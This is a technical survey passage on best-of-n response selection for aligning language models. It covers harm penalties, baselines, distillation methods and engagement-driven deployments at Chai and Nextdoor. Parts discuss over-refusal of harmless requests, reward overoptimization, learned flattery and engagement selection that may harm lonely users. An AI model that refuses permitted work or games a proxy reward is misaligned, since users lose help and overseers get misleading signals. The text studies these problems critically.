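Recent systems often subtract a penalty for harm instead of applying a threshold. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each candidate by *r* − λ*c*, where *r* is its helpfulness and *c* its estimated harm. They choose λ on a small set of prompts so that the average harm meets a budget. A larger λ never increases the average harm in the distribution they analyse, so a binary search can find the right value.

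In the ibuprofen example, let *c* be the probability that an answer is unsafe. Then C is selected for λ up to 0.4, B for λ between 0.4 and 45, and the refusal for larger λ. Best-of-n performed best among the tested methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model.

The budget limits average harm, not the harm of each answer. If nine answers have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 50, the average is 5, which meets a budget of 10. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) therefore reports the share of responses that individually stay within the budget, which would be 90% in the example above. Chittepu and colleagues calculate λ for a distribution that best-of-n only approximates, so a developer should measure harm at the n the system will use.

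*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that selecting among 10 candidates with reward and cost models made over 90% of responses safe, compared with 60% for an earlier training method called Safe RLHF. The candidates came from a model already fine-tuned for safety, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

Selecting for factuality is harder because the scorer has to check many claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that no method can verify a long answer both automatically and reliably, and that one recent method can take several minutes per response. That is too slow for a chatbot, even one that checks all the candidates in parallel.

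### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes *over-refusal* as a side effect of safety training, in which a model becomes safer on harmful prompts but refuses more harmless ones. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning refused harmless factual questions more often than the paper's own models did, and suggests that overoptimization for harmlessness may be the cause. This evidence is only indirect for best-of-n, but selecting by a harmlessness score creates the same pressure to refuse.

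The refusal rate on harmful prompts means little on its own, since a system that refuses everything scores 100%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines this rate with the refusal rate on harmless prompts in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything still earns an F1 of 67%, so developers should look at the two rates separately.

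In tests of *RISA* (2026), a method that inspects a response before deciding whether to replace it, a higher refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could weaken protection on harmful prompts. The paper concludes that each model needs its own calibrated threshold. Checking refusals before returning them can recover some useful answers. For one model, the method corrected 22 of 52 refusals of harmless prompts and wrongly changed 2 of 148 other responses.

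### Where the protection ends

The reference model still produces the bad responses, so users can receive them if a scoring service fails. A system should therefore return the fallback when it can't obtain a score.

The filter also protects only against problems that its scorer can detect. When Sparrow's testers looked for harm in general rather than violations of a particular rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed kinds of harm that none of the rules covered. A filter that scores one response at a time can't detect a bias that appears only across many responses, such as rarely mentioning women when users ask about notable scientists.

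A developer should measure violations among the returned answers separately for each rule. Detecting rare violations requires large tests. Finding none in 100 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.21% takes about 1,400 answers without a violation.

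## Using best-of-n as a baseline in preference-learning research

Researchers who develop new ways to train language models on human preferences often use best-of-n as a baseline. Best-of-n needs no further training once a reward model exists, and it has one main setting, n, whereas reinforcement learning has a learning rate, a batch size, a KL penalty and several more. It also helps researchers diagnose failures. When a trained model gives poor answers, either the reward model or the training algorithm could be at fault. If best-of-n gives good answers with the same reward model, the training algorithm is the more likely cause.

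Malik and colleagues argue that best-of-n is better seen as a way to spend more computation on each answer than as an alternative to training, because it doesn't change the model's weights. They still consider comparing best-of-n with training valid in some contexts, such as measuring how far each method moves from the reference model.

### Comparing measures of summary quality, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to compare automatic measures of summary quality as optimization targets. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, selected the one each measure scored highest, and had people judge the results. They tested ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary, and three reward models, one of them an early version trained on about three-quarters as much data. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and at a much lower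 level than with any of the reward models.

Best-of-n suited this test because it is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so the researchers didn't have to tune a KL penalty for each measure. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's preferences on about 57% of pairs from a supervised model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

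They also compared best-of-n with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. At the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO model was farther from the reference model in KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues mention this result only briefly in an appendix and didn't publish the ratings, so it is weak evidence by itself. Gao and colleagues found the same difference in KL divergence in a 2022 experiment.

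### WebGPT's comparison with reinforcement learning, 2021

Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages before writing an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, producing what they call the behaviour-cloned model. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and optimized against it using either PPO or best-of-n with 4, 16 or 64 samples, where each sample was a complete browsing session with its answer.

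Best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter cloned model, and PPO won 58%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that people would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons why best-of-n did better:

- It made more attempts and so used more computation per answer.
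- The web is unpredictable, and with many sessions the system could visit more sites and judge afterwards what it had found.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from cloned models and best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning needs its settings tuned, and best-of-n doesn't.

The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these four factors. The first two are real advantages of selection, but they require extra computation on every request. The third and fourth depend on how the team collected its data and how much tuning it did, so another team could get a different gap.

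Since ordinary reinforcement learning had added so little to selection, they proposed training a model specifically to do well under best-of-n. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) is one of several later papers on this idea. Its baselines include a method by Chow and colleagues that credits only the highest-scoring response in each group of samples.

The 175-billion-parameter PPO model was also much farther from its starting point, with a KL divergence of about 12 nats when training stopped. Best-of-64 can't exceed 3.17 nats, and best-of-n would need roughly 440,000 samples to reach 12.

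Nakano and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more samples, judging the results with a separate reward model. They found that it was generally worth using some best-of-n sampling, but not too much. The table lists the three efficient combinations they chose for their main tests, with a rough estimate of the computation each one uses (parameters multiplied by samples).

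| Parameters | n | Cost relative to the smallest system |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | about 3,700 |

Model size grows 230-fold from the smallest system to the largest, while n grows only 16-fold, so most of the increase in compute comes from using a larger model.

People preferred the largest system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations and hired new judges, whom they gave minimal instructions. They consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, because both sets of answers had references that judges could check and were written in a similar style. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the largest system's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

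### The best-of-128 baseline for DPO, 2023

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the usual reward model loss but replaces the reward with

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training. Lowering the loss therefore makes preferred responses more probable, relative to the reference model, than rejected ones.

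The best-of-n baseline in "Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) used a reward model trained on the same preference data as DPO to pick the highest-scoring of n samples from the supervised model. The values of n were 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128, and performance levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of best-of-n. On single-turn dialogue, DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better, with each method at its best temperature.

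In dialogue, the researchers had tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. They therefore also used best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO-level performance, partly because both methods optimize the same reward. Given WebGPT's results, this proxy is more likely to overstate PPO's performance than to understate it. But best-of-128 stays within 3.9 nats of the reference model, and PPO can move much farther, which can improve or worsen its outputs. The result shows that DPO can match best-of-128, but it is only indirect evidence that DPO beats a well-tuned PPO run on dialogue.

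The paper also compared GPT-4's judgments of the summaries with people's. The table shows how often each judge preferred a method's summaries to those of PPO at temperature 0.

| Method | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt asking for concise summaries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

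With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it ranked PPO above DPO, whereas people ranked DPO higher. The prompt that asked for concision brought GPT-4 closer to people on DPO, but it still scored the supervised model 11 points lower than people did. This check covered only summaries, so GPT-4's judgments of dialogue have less support.

### Best-of-n as a reference curve, 2025–2026

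Researchers can plot the reward of best-of-n against its KL divergence from the reference model for many values of n, then compare trained models with the resulting curve. A model below the curve has gained less reward than best-of-n does at the same KL divergence. The comparison is more useful if best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested whether it is.

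They estimate the limit from the reference model's own samples, without training anything. Give each sampled response with reward *r*_i the weight *w*_i = *e*^(r_i/λ), where λ is the KL penalty. The largest possible gain and the divergence at which it occurs are then approximately

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}-\bar r,\qquad D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}-\log\bar w$$

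where *r̄* and *w̄* are plain averages. For four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, λ = 1 gives a gain of 0.99 at 0.44 nats, and λ = 0.5 gives 1.34 at 0.93 nats. Repeating this for many values of λ traces the whole limit. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for a reliable curve, and the main experiment used 10,000.

They compared this limit with best-of-n for n up to 10,000, with PPO, and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to each prompt. They used a 7-billion-parameter model for a safety task and a 1-billion-parameter model for summarization. The table shows the largest gain from any run within the range of divergence they studied.

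| Method | Safety: reward gain | Share of the limit | Summaries: reward gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best PPO runs on summaries out of their main plot because the results were so noisy. The PPO run shown in that plot gained 0.187.

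Best-of-n and the limit agree at the largest n partly because of how the limit was estimated. The estimate is a weighted average of the rewards in a pool of 10,000 samples, so it can't exceed the highest reward in that pool, which is what best-of-10,000 would return. This problem mostly disappears at smaller n, where best-of-n also stayed close to the limit. The shortfall of PPO and GRPO is harder to interpret, since a better training recipe might reduce it.

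Theory supports the result under certain conditions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that best-of-n approaches the optimal KL-penalised model as n grows, but it assumed a linear reward and a memoryless language model, in which tokens don't depend on earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models with memory and derives the divergence per token between the two distributions as responses get longer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the existing results also require bounded rewards and other regularity conditions.

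Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gain on the same reward that each method optimized, so their curve shows how efficiently a method raises the proxy reward. A method below the curve could still produce answers that people prefer.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The rules below apply to any comparison between best-of-n and a trained model.

1. Use the same reward model and the same test prompts for both methods. If the training method has no reward model, train one for best-of-n on the same preference data, as the DPO paper did. Otherwise, the method with the better reward model would seem superior even if it were no better at optimizing. Keep the test prompts out of all training too, since a trained model can memorise answers to them and best-of-n can't. Nakano and colleagues used separate questions for imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

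2. Tune how the reference model is trained and sampled before measuring any improvement over it. When Nakano and colleagues tuned the cloned model's training length and temperature, much of the original gap between it and reinforcement learning disappeared. A badly tuned reference model makes every other method look good. Temperature matters for the trained model as well: in the DPO paper's test with people, PPO at temperature 1 won only 17% of comparisons against the same model at temperature 0. Best-of-n needs some randomness, so each method should have its own best temperature.

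3. Tune the training method with comparable care and report how many runs it took. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' 13 PPO runs on safety, the largest gain per run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084. Against the worst run, best-of-n's gain looks three times as large, but against the best run it is only 31% larger.

4. Judge the answers with people or with a model that neither method optimized, and check a model judge against people. In the normal model used earlier, reporting the proxy reward would double best-of-n's apparent gain at a correlation of 0.5. It would also penalise a trained model that had improved in ways the reward model misses. A separate judge can still be biased, as GPT-4's reversed ranking of DPO and PPO shows.

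5. Report win rates with and without a correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from which systems wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero, as if the lengths were equal. This lowered their trained models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the largest model. Without a correction, the method that writes more gets credit for length alone. For example, if the coefficient on length is 1 and a method's answers are 30% longer, a raw win rate of 65% becomes 59%. The correction can also remove a real benefit when the extra length is useful, which is why both figures belong in the paper.

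6. Show a curve over n, with checkpoints of the trained model on the same plot. A single small n makes the baseline too weak, and a very large one may include overoptimization. Stopping at n = 4 in the DPO paper would have understated best-of-n, because performance kept rising until at least 64. If the paper highlights one value of n, choose it on separate prompts. State whether the comparison holds KL divergence or computation constant, because the first tends to favour best-of-n and the second the trained model.

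7. Disclose the cost of each answer and of training. A win for best-of-128 over a single response from a trained model hides a 128-fold difference in the number of responses generated. The reverse omission flatters the trained model, whose training may have been expensive. If one response took one GPU-second, the extra computation for best-of-16 would match the 320 GPU-days of Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning after about 1.8 million requests, and for best-of-64 after about 440,000. A further test is to apply the same n to the trained model. Liu and colleagues note that selection combines naturally with both PPO and DPO, and the result shows whether training still helps once both systems can choose among several answers.

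## Training a model to reproduce the selected answers

When best-of-n gives good answers but takes too much compute per request, a developer can train the language model to write such answers directly. The developer samples and selects answers only during training, and the deployed model generates one response to each prompt without a reward model.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method is a loop, which developers often call *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*.

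1. Sample n responses to each training prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, as if people had written them as demonstrations.
4. Repeat with the new model.

One round with 50,000 prompts and n = 16 generates 800,000 responses. Best-of-16 generates 15 more responses per request than the fine-tuned model, so using the fine-tuned model avoids generating 800,000 responses after about 53,000 requests. This doesn't count the compute used for fine-tuning.

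Step 3 minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{bon}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where π is the model in training and π_bon is the distribution of the answers that best-of-n returns. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the two distributions are the same. A single response would then have the same win rate as best-of-n.

Repeating the loop multiplies the effective n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that best-of-n from a model that already reproduces best-of-n equals best-of-n² from the original model. Three rounds at n = 4, if each is reproduced perfectly, therefore give best-of-64 with only 12 samples per prompt. But if answers get worse beyond n = 30, the third round passes that point, even though no round used more than four samples per prompt.

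Meta used this kind of loop in 2023 for Llama 2, its family of open-weight models. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on best-of-n outputs so that it would imitate best-of-n sampling. In 2023, Dong and colleagues also published a similar method, RAFT. STaR (2022), an earlier, related method for reasoning tasks, trains a model on its own responses that reach the right answer.

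Fine-tuning on the winners alone did poorly in two controlled comparisons. With n = 8, *BoNBoN Alignment* found only a marginal improvement over the reference model. Amini and colleagues tried values of n from 10 to 600 and found that the trained models moved too far from the reference model for the reward they gained. These results suggest that the loop needs a lot of data, since it discards n − 1 of every n responses and the information in their scores. Both tests used language models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, so they don't show that the loop failed for Llama 2.

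### Matching the whole distribution

Three methods from 2024 use the discarded responses too. They rely on a formula for the probability that best-of-n returns a particular response *y*. If every response has a different reward, this is

$$\pi_{\text{bon}}(y)=p_{\le}(y)^n-p_{<}(y)^n$$

where p_≤ is the chance that one draw from the reference model is no better than *y*, and p_< is the chance that it is worse. Suppose a response has a probability of 10%. If it is the best possible response, best-of-4 returns it 34% of the time. If 60% of responses are worse and 30% are better, best-of-4 returns it 11% of the time.

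*Variational best-of-n*, the method of Amini and colleagues, minimises the KL divergence of the trained model from this distribution, KL(π ‖ π_bon). The objective penalises the model for writing responses that best-of-n would rarely return. A close approximation is to maximise

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log u(y)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *u* is the response's quantile among the reference model's responses. This is ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the quantile as the reward and a penalty weight of 1/(n − 1). Because of the logarithm, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd earns as much as moving one from the median to the top. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to avoid bad responses. The scale of the reward model's scores has no effect.

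The developer estimates the quantiles before training by sampling and scoring responses from the reference model. Amini and colleagues found that the estimates hardly changed beyond 200 samples per prompt. At n = 10, even 32 samples gave competitive results. Raising n requires no more samples, because n is only a number in the formula, but it magnifies errors in the quantiles. At n = 100, mistaking a response at the 98th percentile for one at the 99th raises its target probability by a factor of 2.7.

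*BOND*, short for best-of-n distillation, combines both directions of the KL divergence:

$$(1-\beta)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{bon}}\,\|\,\pi)+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{bon}})$$

Minimising the first term amounts to fine-tuning on the winners, which pushes the model to cover everything best-of-n might return and, used alone, can spread probability too widely. The second term is the variational objective, which can make the outputs too uniform when used alone. Sessa and colleagues compared weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on news summaries with n = 8. The equal mixture came close to best-of-n by both measures and raised reward quantiles about as much as the second term alone. Fine-tuning on the winners alone did worse, as it had in the other two papers.

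BOND's practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly imitates best-of-2. At each step it draws one response from the model in training and two from an *anchor*, a slowly updated average of the model's past weights. It trains the model towards the better anchor response and penalises the model's own response only if both anchor responses beat it. The penalty is log 16 so that a median response, which loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, receives an average penalty of log 2, the same as under the log-quantile reward.

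J-BOND has no fixed n because its anchor keeps improving. On Gemma 7B, a Google language model, it achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. This comparison used the training reward, so the developer needs a separate gold measure to decide when to stop. Google used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version outperformed a Mistral model of similar size on safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to J-BOND.

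### Learning from the worst candidate

BoNBoN avoids reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the developer samples n responses once and keeps the best, *y*_b, and the worst, *y*_w. The method adds a second loss to ordinary fine-tuning on the best response:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k\right)^2$$

The first two terms measure how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the best and worst responses. The last term is the average amount best-of-n itself would widen that gap, which is 1 at n = 2, 5.5 at n = 4 and 18.15 at n = 8. Because this target comes from theory, the developer doesn't have to tune the strength of the contrast.

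The contrast loss doesn't work well alone, because a model can widen the gap by making both responses less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls further. In the experiments, the lost probability tended to move to very long responses. Fine-tuning on the best response prevents this by keeping its probability high.

| Method | What training tries to match | Responses sampled per training prompt |
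|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the winners | The answers best-of-n returns | n per round |
| Variational best-of-n | Their probabilities, weighted by what the model now writes | About 200 in advance, then one per step |
| J-BOND | Both, for best-of-2 from a moving anchor | Three per step |
| BoNBoN | The winners, and the gap between best and worst | n, once |

### How much of the gain survives

*BoNBoN Alignment* trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue with n = 8. One response from the trained model beat one from the reference model about 85% of the time, while best-of-8 sampling would win at most 88.9% of the time. The reference model would win 50% of the time against itself, so training achieved about 90% of the possible gain. Models trained with DPO or a related method had to change much more to reach a similar win rate, and in some cases the average length of their answers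 nearly doubled.

This 90% is a share of the proxy gain, because the reward model that selected the training responses was also used to evaluate the results. A high win rate against a weak reference model is also weak evidence of absolute quality. For example, a BoNBoN model asked whether the world is flat or round began its answer with "The world is flat to a great extent".

Amini and colleagues tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with n = 100 and a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Best-of-n had the highest win rate at all four sampling temperatures, and variational best-of-n came closest to it. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 0.75 or 1. BoNBoN was competitive only at the two lower temperatures. The trained models did about as well on topics missing from their training data as on familiar ones, which matters because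 trained models, unlike best-of-n selection, have to generalise to new prompts.

In another test, on writing positive film reviews, they looked at which trained models had the best win rate for their KL divergence. Half of these models came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from PPO and BoNBoN. BoNBoN's small share conflicts with the strong results in its own paper. Each paper was written by the inventors of one of the competing methods, and neither settles which method is better. In both papers, actual best-of-n outperforms every model trained to imitate it.

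### Training a model for use with best-of-n

A developer who will keep using best-of-n needs a model that is more likely to write an excellent candidate, even if it also writes more bad ones, because selection discards the bad ones.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are each 0.64 nats from the reference model. Model A reproduces best-of-4 perfectly. Model B writes a response from the reference model's top tenth 55% of the time and otherwise a random one from the rest. With one sample each, A beats the reference model 80% of the time and B beats it 73% of the time. If all three models use best-of-4, A still beats the reference model 80% of the time, but B now beats it 86% of the time.

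Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train for this second situation in three steps. They first *calibrate* the reward by replacing each score with its quantile among 100 responses from the reference model to the same prompt. They then transform the quantile *u* and train with KL-penalised reinforcement learning, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{t\,u(y)}\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

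With *t* = 10, a response at the median gets a reward of 148, one at the 90th percentile about 8,100 and one at the very top about 22,000. Moving from the 90th percentile to the top therefore adds more reward than moving from the bottom to the 90th percentile, whereas the logarithm in BOND emphasizes differences near the bottom. When no two responses tie, the win rate and KL divergence that result from a transformation don't depend on the language model or the reward model, so the developer can choose *t* by calculation before training.

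In tests with a PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model as the judge, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The model trained with *t* = 10 also beat the competing methods at n = 2 and n = 32, so the developer doesn't have to know n exactly in advance.

The same approach can defend against an attacker who samples n responses and keeps the most harmful one. The worst responses matter most in this case, so Balashankar and colleagues used a transformation that emphasizes the bottom of the scale. It raised the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5% when models were compared on the worst of their n responses.

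For tasks with right and wrong answers, Chow and colleagues derive how much each problem should count in training. If *p* is the chance that one sample fails, one version of their method gives each right answer that best-of-n returns a weight of

$$\frac{n\,p^{\,n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^{\,n}}$$

At n = 32, the weight on a problem is 0.85 if the model solves it 1% of the time, 0.13 if it solves it 10% of the time, and almost zero if it solves it half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model might still fail to solve in 32 attempts.

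One set of experiments tested several versions of this training with Gemma 2B on competition mathematics. Training with the verifier that would later choose the answer raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, but hardly changed coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Training with the answer key instead raised coverage at 32 samples from 60.0% to 67.0%, but improved best-of-32 accuracy much less. Developers therefore have to decide before training which scorer will choose the final answer.

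*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups BOND with these two methods as "inference-aware training". They differ in practice, though, because BOND trains a model to answer with one sample, while the other two train it to generate several samples for selection.

### What training gives up

A model trained to imitate best-of-n gains less from further selection than the reference model does. If the reference model's scores are normally distributed, choosing the best of four of its samples raises the expected score by 1.03 standard deviations. Choosing the best of four samples from a model that perfectly reproduces best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-64, which raises the expected score by only 0.58 of those standard deviations over best-of-16. If training also narrows the range of answers more than best-of-n would, some good answers may become too rare to find.

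Changing the reward model also becomes harder. If it turns out to favour flattery, replacing it is no longer enough, because the trained model will still tend to flatter until developers retrain it, preferably starting from the reference model. Developers should therefore keep the reference model and, for methods that use a fixed dataset, all n candidates for each prompt, so that a new reward model can rescore them without the need to generate them again.

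Training on the selected answers also spreads reward model errors further than best-of-n does. An overrated candidate in best-of-n affects only one answer, but once it becomes a training example, the model may repeat its faults on prompts where the reward model would have chosen correctly. Repeated rounds compound the error, because each one samples from a model that is already more likely to produce it. For example, if length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score and each round reproduces best-of-4 perfectly, answers are 0.31 standard deviations longer after one round and 0.70 after three.

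Training also lacks best-of-n's limit on how much more likely a response can become. The drift towards very long answers under BoNBoN's contrast loss shows this. A developer should therefore have people, or a reward model not used in training, compare the trained model with best-of-n at the n it imitates. The comparison should include kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data.

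## Running best-of-n in products and frontier systems

Companies rarely publish how they select responses for real users. In 2023, a chatbot company and a neighbourhood social network each published the number of candidates, the scorer, the training signal and the results of live tests. Frontier laboratories have disclosed less about how they sample and select responses.

### Chai's chatbots

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The reference model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because conversation data had made its replies bland. For each reply, the system drew four candidates and returned the one that a reward model built on GPT-2 scored highest. The smallest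 reward model had 124 million parameters, so scoring added little computation.

The labels came from what users did after each reply. One type of label marked a reply as good if the user kept talking, and later versions required at least two more messages. Another marked it as bad if the user pressed the button for a new reply, and a third used star ratings. The company collected 50 million labelled partial conversations this way without paying annotators.

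In live tests, random groups of users talked to the chatbot with or without selection, and the researchers compared the average number of user messages per conversation. Reward models trained on 12 million examples raised this average by 51% with the first kind of label and by 21% with the second. The abstract gives a figure of up to 70%, but no table in the paper shows more than 51%, and the preprint still contains unfilled placeholders. The results also varied between tests by more than the stated margins of error. One reward model lengthened conversations by 28% in one test and by 37% in another.

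Irvine and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system mattered.

| Change | Effect on conversation length |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training data for the reward model | +11.4 percentage points |
| Ten times as many parameters in the reward model | +5.0 percentage points |
| 8 candidates instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| 16 candidates instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| One second of added delay | −3.0% |
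| Two seconds of added delay | −6.1% |

If the harm from delay keeps growing at the same rate, 8 candidates stop being worthwhile once they add about 2.3 seconds to the wait, and 16 once they add about 4.5 seconds. The company stayed at n = 4 to balance quality, waiting time and computing cost. Collecting ten times as much data helped nearly as much as quadrupling n, without adding to the cost of each reply.

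The most useful test ran for 30 days and followed new users to see how many were still active at the end.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The company's ordinary tests tracked conversation length for about twelve hours, so a team that relied on them alone would have picked the wrong label.

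### Nextdoor's email subject lines

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, applied selection to the subject lines of notification emails from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each email contains one post, and the subject line used to be the post's first few words. ChatGPT's alternatives were more informative but often read like advertising. Its subject line for one petition, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", had a click rate 56% as high as that of the post's opening words.

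The deployed system has two candidates, ChatGPT's line and the post's opening words, and sends the one a reward model scores higher. This is best-of-2 only in a loose sense, because the candidates come from different sources.

To collect labels, the researchers sent both lines for the same post to different groups of users. A line won if its click rate was more than 10% higher than the other's. They dropped closer pairs and posts with fewer than 300 emails. These labels are probably noisy. If 5% of recipients click, a post with the average 600 emails gives each line about 15 clicks, so a 10% difference could easily be chance.

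The reward model was the smallest GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on about 50,000 labelled pairs to answer whether a line was engaging, with the log-probability of "yes" as the score. It picked the winner 67% of the time, compared with 42.5% for an untuned GPT-3.5 model. That is only about seven points better than always choosing the post's own words, which would be right about 60% of the time because ChatGPT's line won only 40% of the training pairs. The precision and recall that Zeng and colleagues report imply that the reward model chose ChatGPT's line for roughly 22% of posts and was right about two-thirds of those.

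Even so, the live results changed sign.

| System | Sessions, compared with the old subject lines |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes a new line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a line from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between the extracted line and the old one | +1% |

Weekly active users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. The companion paper *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) repeats the session figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. Much of the improvement over ChatGPT alone must come from letting the system keep the old line, which it did for most posts.

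Zeng and colleagues also tried ordinary best-of-n, sampling several lines from ChatGPT. The average reward score at n = 5 was 42% higher than for a single line, but a live test with up to five candidates showed no clear gain over the two-candidate system. They suspect noise, since the groups in this test didn't share stored outputs, but a weak scorer would produce the same pattern.

### Selecting for engagement

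Both companies used best-of-n to get people to click, talk or return. If alignment means moving a model's output towards what its developers want, both systems succeeded. Neither experiment directly measured whether the systems also gave users what they wanted.

There is a reasonable case for behavioural labels because they come from the system's users and reflect real choices, whereas a paid annotator can only guess what a stranger would enjoy. A user who asks for a new reply is close to explicitly complaining about the old one, and a subject line is ineffective if nobody opens the email.

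But people also click on things that disappoint them, and they may carry on a conversation they later regret. For one post, Nextdoor's reward model replaced "Good morning neighbors." with a line about the writer's boyfriend leaving her and taking the only car. That line attracted more clicks, but we don't know whether it served the writer or the neighbours who opened the email. The concern is greater with a chatbot that plays a friend, because a lonely user who can't stop talking to it would count as a success on every measure Chai used except perhaps the star ratings.

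In Chai's results, ranking the labels by conversation length gave nearly the opposite order from ranking them by retention. Both measure engagement, so there is little reason to assume that either one tracks users' wellbeing. To show that one does, a company would need a different kind of gold measure, such as asking users a week later whether the time was well spent. Selection aligned the two engagement systems with a company metric, whereas Sparrow and GopherCite at least had people judge rule-breaking or factual support.

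### Parallel attempts in frontier systems

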